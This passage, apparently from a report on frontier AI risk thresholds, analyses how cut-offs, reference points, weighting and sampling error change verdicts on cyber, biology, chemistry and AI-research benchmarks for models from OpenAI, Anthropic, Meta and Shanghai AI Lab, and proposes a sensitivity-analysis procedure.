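Failure in all ten attempts is likewise weak reassurance, since it is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list such models as below 5%. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed a stated rate, such as 5%, would guard against lucky runs, but somebody would have to justify that rate. Mythos Preview's six successes would pass the 5% test, because the lower end of their interval is 26%. GPT-5.5's two would fail it, because the lower end is about 3%.

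Fixing the token budget matters too, because success rises with the number of tokens and has shown no sign of levelling off. An attacker with a larger budget could succeed with a model that failed the official test.

The practical case for a shared minimum is strong. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" for cybersecurity in April 2026 and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed more of the attacks that month, but the result triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold (an earlier version had put off defining one). The proposed rule would have applied to both models. It is now useful mainly as the lowest of several thresholds, since the strongest models far exceed it. Anterola and colleagues suggest higher thresholds for finding vulnerabilities without human help and for breaking into well-defended targets, but they don't give a complete numerical rule for either.

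### Why biology gets no number

The same formula produces no cut-off for biological weapons. Cyber attacks are frequent enough for researchers to count them and check an estimate against what happened. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is close to zero, nobody has observed P for the whole process, and h is hypothetical. Experts can guess all three, but there is no record of past attacks to check their guesses against.

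Anterola and colleagues divide the process into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. If every stage is necessary, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of getting through the planning and then a 1% chance of completing everything after it, which makes the overall chance 0.4%. A model that raises the chance of getting through the planning to 90% raises the overall chance to 0.9%.

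That increase is only half a percentage point, but it makes the chance of success 2.25 times what it was. It would cross a threshold set at a doubling of success, even though the physical work remained almost impossible for the novice. The paper therefore specifies that uplift must be concentrated at the bottlenecks, which are acquiring materials, formulating the agent and delivering it. This restriction fits the present evidence that models help most with information. But if an attack could kill millions of people, an additional half a percentage point per attempt may be intolerable even when it comes from other steps, and a threshold restricted to the bottlenecks would not count it.

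Some stages also have alternative routes. If there are three independent ways to acquire a material, each with a 10% chance of success, someone who tries all three has a 27% chance of getting it. A calculation that considers only one route would understate the danger.

For biology, the paper describes a future rule. Experts would estimate uplift at each stage, and a computer would combine their uncertain estimates in thousands of simulated scenarios. The threshold would be reached when the 90th percentile of the results hit a chosen ratio, such as two. Read literally, this means that a 10% chance of doubled success would be enough. The estimates for the bottleneck stages are still missing. No existing test combines coverage of the full process, room for models to improve, and validation by more than one organisation. A consortium led by the research group FAR.AI is working on the problem.

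### A speed test for AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure how fast models are improving instead of modelling harm. Their threshold is crossed when progress over at least three months is at least five times as fast as the earlier trend.

The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, which describes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". Anthropic sets its threshold at twice the normal rate of progress, measured over a year. If "several" means three, both thresholds amount to one additional year of progress. A year at twice the normal rate adds one year. At five times the normal rate, each month adds four months, so three months add twelve.

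The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate is 16.4 points a year, based on two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 16 points and 357 days apart. The newer rate is 2.66 times the baseline, which is well short of five. It is above Anthropic's factor of two, but over 134 days it amounts to only about 0.6 years more progress than the baseline rate would have produced.

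This is the most usable of the paper's three results, because outsiders can calculate it from published scores. It is also deliberately undemanding, since the aim was to find a line that all three companies had already implicitly accepted. By the time the scores show a jump, the company already has the faster-improving model and can use it for research. Delaying a release also lowers a company's measured rate of progress. The test doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress increases the other risks whatever its cause. That is reasonable, but it makes this a different threshold from the ones the companies wrote.

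### Comparing with models already released

A company can also ask how much its model adds to the risk from models that people can already use. This is called marginal risk, and developers have a serious argument for considering it. If a rival has released a model that gives novices the same help with weaker safeguards, an attacker will use that one. Further restrictions on the company's own model then burden honest users and prevent little harm. OpenAI notes that such a release would limit how far its own safeguards could reduce risk. Google DeepMind and Anthropic make the related point that overall risk depends on what every developer does.

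OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in this situation if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that adjusting them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly announces the adjustment. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

The objection is that total risk can rise gradually, as Ziosi and colleagues warned. Suppose every company may release a model that adds up to 20% to the risk from the models already available. If each release adds the full 20%, the risk is about 2.5 times its original level after five releases and more than six times after ten, even though no company has broken the rule. OpenAI's last condition prevents it from falling to the level of the most careless developer, but that developer still sets the standard the others have to beat.

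The same drift can happen in the speed test. If the speed of progress doubles every year and evaluators always compare it with the previous year's speed, the ratio stays at two and never reaches five. If they compare it with a fixed starting year instead, the ratio reaches eight after three years. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed period for this reason.

A fixed baseline becomes harder to reproduce as the years pass, because evaluators cannot return a control group to the conditions of 2021. They can come closer by blocking AI tools and AI-written search results, or by recording a control group's results once and giving later groups the same tasks under the same conditions, provided the tasks and answers stay secret.

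Marginal risk still matters when deciding how to respond to a dangerous model. A rival model that is already public may change which safeguards are worth having, but it doesn't change what a novice can do with the new model. OpenAI's written rules treat safeguards and capability separately, since the clause about rivals lets the company adjust its safeguards but doesn't change the 2021 comparison. An evaluator can do the same by reporting uplift over the fixed baseline first, and the difference from rival models separately.

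## How the choice changes the verdict on the same models

Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 report gives raw scores for 18 models, expert baselines for several tests and the lab's own warning levels, so anyone can change a reference point, recompute the result and measure how much the choice matters. The models are well behind today's, but the arithmetic is the same for any model.

### One set of scores on three scales

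The lab ran the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, where guessing scores 25% and the expert baselines are 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry. The last column below uses different reference points. It sets the worst model tested to 0 and the best to 1, as the lab does for other benchmarks when it calculates a general capability score.

| Test and model | Raw score | Ceiling at experts | Ceiling at full marks | Worst model 0, best model 1 |
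|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, o4-mini | 87.7% | 62.7/35.5 = 1.77 | 62.7/75 = 0.84 | 16.1/16.1 = 1.00 |
| Biology, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 60.2/35.5 = 1.70 | 60.2/75 = 0.80 | 13.6/16.1 = 0.84 |
| Biology, Qwen-2.5-7b | 73.5% | 48.5/35.5 = 1.37 | 48.5/75 = 0.65 | 1.9/16.1 = 0.12 |
| Chemistry, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.4% | 54.4/18.3 = 2.97 | 54.4/75 = 0.73 | 26.2/26.2 = 1.00 |
| Chemistry, o4-mini | 71.8% | 46.8/18.3 = 2.56 | 46.8/75 = 0.62 | 18.6/26.2 = 0.71 |
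| Chemistry, Qwen-2.5-7b | 53.7% | 28.7/18.3 = 1.57 | 28.7/75 = 0.38 | 0.5/26.2 = 0.02 |

Chemistry looks more dangerous than biology with experts as the ceiling, since the best model there reaches 2.97 against 1.77 in biology, but biology looks more dangerous with full marks as the ceiling, at 0.84 against 0.73. The ranking reverses for every model in the lab's results, including the ones it tested both with and without extended reasoning. This happens because experts scored 35.5 points above chance in biology and only 18.3 in chemistry, so with experts as the ceiling, each point a model gains in chemistry counts almost twice as much.

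Qwen-2.5-7b, a small model that anyone can download, scores above expert level in both subjects, but it is close to zero in both on the scale that runs from the worst model to the best. An evaluator with a cut-off at expert level would flag it in both subjects, while one with a cut-off halfway to full marks would flag it only in biology.

Two evaluators who both use the experts as their reference point can still disagree about which subject is more worrying. Qwen-2.5-7b beats the experts by 13.0 percentage points in biology and 10.4 in chemistry, so an evaluator who uses the simple difference would worry more about biology. One who uses the rescaled score would worry more about chemistry.

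The case for chemistry is weak because the baseline reportedly comes from two people. If they had averaged 51.5% instead of 43.3%, o4-mini would have come out level in the two subjects, and a panel of two can easily be wrong by eight points. Every model beat the experts in both subjects, a finding that doesn't depend on the ceiling but does depend on the same tiny panels. The finding is also less alarming than it sounds, because in earlier work cited by the lab, GPT-4 answered 60 to 75% of WMDP correctly, while a range of models gave people no significant advantage over using the internet alone.

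### Averaging error rates into a safety score

Shanghai AI Lab sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models are suitable for routine deployment with monitoring, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red-zone models warrant suspending development or deployment. To compare models with its yellow lines, the lab converts test results into a "safety score", where higher is safer.

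For laboratory protocols, the safety score is the average error rate on two tests. BioLP-Bench has 800 cases in which a model must find the mistake that would make a protocol fail. ProtocolQA is a multiple-choice test about fixing experiments that went wrong. The lab sets the yellow line at the score the experts would get.

| | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4% | 79.0% | (0.616 + 0.210)/2 = 0.41 |
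| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.8% | (0.549 + 0.352)/2 = 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% | 63.9% | (0.554 + 0.361)/2 = 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 76.9% | (0.791 + 0.231)/2 = 0.51 |

No model falls below the line, so the lab puts protocol troubleshooting in the green zone. Yet o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both beat the experts on BioLP-Bench. They stay above the line because their weaker results on ProtocolQA offset this in the average. A rule that flagged a model for beating the experts on any single test would have flagged both.

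The average also treats a point on one test as equal to a point on the other, although the floors differ. BioLP-Bench is open-ended, so guessing scores about 0%, while guessing among ProtocolQA's five options scores 20%. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is expert performance, o4-mini scores 1.17 on BioLP-Bench and 0.76 on ProtocolQA, for an average of 0.97, or nearly expert level. If 1 is instead a perfect score, the two scores become 0.45 and 0.56, and o4-mini looks stronger on ProtocolQA than on BioLP-Bench.

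Sampling error alone could move o4-mini across the line. If ProtocolQA has 108 questions, the number OpenAI uses for its own version, the safety score has a standard error of about 0.025. The 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 0.50, which includes the line at 0.41 even if the expert figure is exact. The lab also acknowledges that it made little effort to elicit the models' full ability, and that better prompting might already have taken them past the threshold. Given both uncertainties, "not ruled out" would have been a fairer label than green.

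The safety score for hazardous biological knowledge has a more serious problem, because it mixes a model's knowledge with its refusal behavior. It averages four numbers: the error rates on WMDP and on a test of predicting whether proteins are toxic, and the refusal rates on two sets of dangerous requests. The yellow line of 0.55 comes from the 60.5% expert baseline on WMDP, a provisional expert figure of 80% for toxicity, and a required refusal rate of 80% on each set.

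A model that gets every knowledge question wrong and refuses nothing scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.50. A model that answers every knowledge question correctly and refuses every dangerous request scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, also 0.50. Both fall in the yellow zone, although only the second has dangerous knowledge to reveal, and only its refusals prevent it from doing so. Among the real models, Qwen-2.5-7b scores 0.35 and o4-mini 0.49, so the less knowledgeable model looks more dangerous because it refuses less. That ranking may be sound for deciding whether to release the two models as they are, but it doesn't show how much dangerous knowledge each model has.

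In chemistry, o4-mini scores 0.511, just below the line of 0.513. Two of the expert figures used to set that line are provisional values of 80% that nobody has measured. One of them is for a test of toxicity and chemical safety on which no model reached 48%. Raising either figure to 82% would lower the line enough for o4-mini to score above it and change zones.

### Warning levels for cyber attacks

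The yellow lines for cyber offence are fixed safety scores rather than comparisons with experts. CyBench consists of 40 professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Its proposed yellow line is a safety score of 0.6, which a model reaches by solving 16 challenges (40%). The best model, DeepSeek-R1, solved ten. PACEbench, the lab's own test, covers longer attacks on realistic targets and has a yellow line of 0.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to it, with a safety score of 0.58.

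Shanghai AI Lab bases both levels on its own test results and offers no threat model or human baseline to explain why danger should begin there. Each level lies somewhat beyond the strongest model tested, so finding every model on the safe side adds little to the raw scores. The lab does call the levels a preliminary reference, and it recommends stronger safeguards for models near them because it cannot rule out that some have already crossed them. It gives no number for the red line because it considers current benchmarks too unrealistic and wants security professionals to make that judgment.

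Human reference points were available for both benchmarks. CyBench records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, and the lab reports that between 28% and 86% of practitioners succeeded on the individual vulnerabilities in PACEbench. Most of the CyBench challenges that the models solved had taken the first team 11 minutes or less, but Qwen-3-32b solved one that had taken 132 minutes. If the warning level were "solves something that took the first human team more than an hour", Qwen-3-32b would trigger it and DeepSeek-R1 would not, although DeepSeek-R1 solved more challenges overall. A single success is weak evidence, but it gives some indication of how hard a challenge the model can solve.

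The warning level also needs a fixed number of attempts. The lab ran each CyBench challenge once, with up to three submissions. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta let models try each challenge ten times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The same model could score below 40% under the first procedure and above 40% under the second.

In February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab published version 1.5 of its report, with PACEbench expanded to 32 environments and new weights.

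| Type of target | Weight in July 2025 | Weight in version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One vulnerable machine | 30% | 20% |
| Several machines, some of them harmless | 20% | 30% |
| A chain of machines, each giving access to the next | 20% | 30% |
| A machine behind a web firewall | 30% | 20% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 0.335. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had scored 0.417 on the original test, so a reader who compared the two scores would conclude that the newer model was less dangerous. Part of the gap is due to the weights, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored 0.38 with the old ones. The rest may reflect harder tasks. The weights also change the ranking. Qwen3-Max scores higher than MiniMax-M2.1 under the new weights (0.19 to 0.15) but would score lower under the old ones (0.18 to 0.22).

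Changing the weights can also change a verdict. An agent that broke into every individual machine, with or without a firewall, but failed whenever it faced a network would score 0.60 under the old weights and 0.40 under the new. It would cross a warning level of 0.5 only under the old weights. The cyber section of version 1.5 doesn't restate the warning level, and the old figure needs to be derived again before it is used with the new weights. Version 1.5 is also inconsistent about the firewall challenges. According to its text, every model failed all three, but its table of scores shows one success each for three models. If the text is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score drops to 0.27.

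The biology and chemistry results were not updated, so those yellow lines still rest on the models of mid-2025.

### Level with experts, behind other open models

Meta's Code World Model is a fairly small model for programming that anyone can download. Before its release, Meta tested it against three other downloadable models: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The table rescales its scores twice, first with experts as the ceiling and then with the best of those three models. (The floors are 25% for WMDP, 6.25% for the three SecureBio tests and zero for BioLP-Bench. The expert figures for WMDP and BioLP-Bench come from Shanghai AI Lab.)

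| Test | Code World Model | Experts | Best open model | Rescaled to experts | Rescaled to best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry | 64.6% | 43.3% | 76.5% | 2.16 | 0.77 |
| WMDP, biology | 78.1% | 60.5% | 86.4% | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| Virology, text-only questions | 23.8% | 22.0% | 40.7% | 1.11 | 0.51 |
| Human pathogens | 31.2% | 31.0% | 48.1% | 1.01 | 0.60 |
| Molecular biology | 32.7% | 33.0% | 47.4% | 0.99 | 0.64 |
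| BioLP-Bench | 17.7% | 38.4% | 25.0% | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The model is about as good as human specialists on the three SecureBio tests, but it is behind at least one model that was already public on every test in the table. Meta relied on the comparison with open models, concluded that a release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risk, and placed the model within its "moderate" risk threshold.

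Both comparisons are correct, but they support different conclusions. An attacker who can already download gpt-oss-120b gains little from a weaker model, so Meta has good grounds for its claim about added risk. But Meta's own framework also describes a danger in absolute terms, as the spread of biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Scoring below gpt-oss-120b is poor evidence about that danger, because gpt-oss-120b scores 2.19 on virology when experts are the ceiling, so a model could score far above experts and still pass Meta's comparison.

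The comparison depends heavily on which models are included. Without gpt-oss-120b, the best open model on virology is Llama 4 Maverick at 27.3%, only 3.5 points ahead of Code World Model. Meta's 95% margins are 7.4 points for Maverick and 6.2 for Code World Model, too wide to show which model is better. The comparison with experts is also uncertain. Code World Model's interval runs from about 18% to 30%, so it could be somewhat worse than virologists or considerably better.

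The model's scores relative to experts also vary, from more than twice expert level on one test to less than half on another. Meta could have reported that the model roughly matches experts on three tests of practical biology and adds little to what gpt-oss-120b already offers. This would be useful both to readers worried about capability and to readers worried about added risk.

### What companies decided

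OpenAI's decisions on GPT-5.6, a family of three models from July 2026, show how a company handles mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as "High" in biology. Four tests inform that threshold, and the best GPT-5.6 scores exceed the cut-off on three of them. The table adds other figures for human performance on the same tests, mostly from OpenAI's earlier publications.

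| Test | Best GPT-5.6 score | Cut-off | Other human figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.5% | 31% | Averages of 22.1% and 40% |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | 43.5% | 54% | Median of 42% |
| Tacit knowledge | 84.1%, with refusals counted as right | 80% | 80th percentile of 63% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.0% | 36.4% | None |

Whether a model matches experts on ProtocolQA depends on which scientists represent expertise. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores slightly above the median scientist and well below the 54% cut-off. OpenAI now describes 54% as the 80th percentile but earlier described it as the panel's consensus score. These are different reference points, so readers need to know which one the cut-off represents.

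OpenAI calls the "High" designation precautionary and says further laboratory studies with human participants might change it. It also suspects that two of the three tests above their cut-offs, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated. Without those two, one test is above its cut-off and one is below, so the designation depended more on precaution than on the number of tests above their cut-offs.

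The company applied its higher "Critical" threshold more mechanically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports that the company skipped one of three tests because the other two had already scored below their cut-offs, so the third could not have changed the outcome under its "majority rule". The skipped test asks a model to predict how well modified virus shells will package genetic material. The July version of Sol had scored 0.529 on it, against a cut-off of 0.600. That is 88% of the way from random ranking to the cut-off, or 77% of the way from the 0.288 scored by a simple method using a free protein model. If a single high score were enough to trigger "Critical", the company would have had to run the test.

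OpenAI was more cautious about cyber attacks. The smallest model, Luna, exceeded the "High" cut-off on capture-the-flag challenges but missed it on CVE-Bench, which measures how consistently a model exploits flaws in web applications. OpenAI still treated Luna as "High", even though one test out of two is not a majority. Luna also completed eight of 13 simulated network attacks, where one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. Allowing repeated attempts can make a skill look substantial even if it looks unreliable on single attempts.

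Anthropic made a similar choice in 2025, when it strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 even though the model's uplift ratio was below the company's stated limit. In both cases, scoring below a cut-off did not lead to a lower classification.

### Does any framework rely on a single score?

A company might object that rescaling is irrelevant because no framework bases its verdict on one number. The GPT-5.6 biology decision supports this objection. OpenAI also considered experts' attempts to misuse the models, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies. If OpenAI had used any of the other human figures in the table as cut-offs, at least three of the four tests would still have been above them, so the choice of expert statistic did not decide the outcome. The rule for combining the tests could have changed the verdict, because none of the GPT-5.6 models would have qualified as "High"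 if every test had to be above its cut-off.

Using many tests helps only if they don't share a weakness. Meta ran a long series of tests and compared the results of each with those of the same three open models. If those models are already dangerous, every comparison is falsely reassuring, and adding more tests would not fix that.

Scores also affect how much other evidence a company collects. If a model scores below the cut-offs, the company may never run the slower, more expensive studies that could show the cut-offs were wrong. The skipped "Critical" test is a small example. Some evaluators have little evidence besides scores. Shanghai AI Lab had no comprehensive uplift studies and no access to the Virology Capabilities Test, so it based its biology zones almost entirely on public benchmarks and the reference points it chose for them.

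The objection therefore holds for well-resourced companies with several independent kinds of evidence, but it is much weaker for outside groups and for any decision where every test uses the same comparison.

### Checking which conclusions survive

Evaluators have to choose reference points, but they can use sensitivity analysis to check whether a conclusion depends on which ones they chose. This takes little more than a spreadsheet.

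1. Before testing the model, record the floor, the ceiling, the cut-off, the treatment of refusals and the rule for combining tests, with a reason for each. Keep this as the main analysis whatever the results turn out to be.
2. At the same time, list the alternatives that a reasonable critic might prefer, such as a median instead of an 80th percentile. Leave out anything that is simply wrong, like a 25% floor for an open-ended test. A list written after the results invites people to pick the version they like.
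3. Recompute the verdict under each alternative, first one at a time and then in combination. Keep the capability threshold fixed. If the cut-off is in rescaled units, convert it back to a raw score each time, so that it is clear whether the standard itself has moved.
4. Find the break-even point, the value at which the verdict changes. For o4-mini on WMDP, chemistry stops looking worse than biology once the chemistry experts reach 51.5%. Readers can then judge for themselves whether such a value is plausible.
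5. Report the conclusions that hold under every alternative, then the ones that don't and what they depend on. If "below the danger level" fails under even one defensible alternative, treat the danger as not ruled out.

The last rule is deliberately lopsided because a false alarm takes up a company's time and causes its users some inconvenience, while a false reassurance could leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The rule would be unworkable if critics could add any alternative they liked, which is another reason to settle the list in advance.

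OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4, for example, scored 65% on its tacit-knowledge test without an adjustment for refusals, and 83.8% if every refusal or incomplete answer counts as correct. The gap implies that the model refused or did not complete about 18.8% of the questions. Either of two expert scores could serve as the cut-off, 63% for the 80th percentile or 80% for the consensus.

| Treatment of declined questions | Score | Against 63% | Against 80% |
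|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 65.0% | Above | Below |
| Credit at the chance level of 25% | 69.7% | Above | Below |
| Leave out | 80.0% | Above | Level |
| Count as right | 83.8% | Above | Above |

GPT-5.4 reaches the 80% consensus cut-off only if it would have correctly answered at least (80 − 65)/18.8, or about four in five, of the questions it declined. That is plausible if it declined because the questions were hazardous, but unlikely if it declined because it didn't know the answers.

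The test has only 60 questions, so the unadjusted 65% has a standard error of about 6 points, and its two-point lead over the 80th percentile could easily be luck. GPT-5.4 scored at least as high as a strong individual expert under every treatment of refusals, though not by a reliable margin under the harshest one. The results also don't rule out performance at the level of the expert consensus. OpenAI could narrow this uncertainty by giving the declined questions to a version of the model without safeguards.
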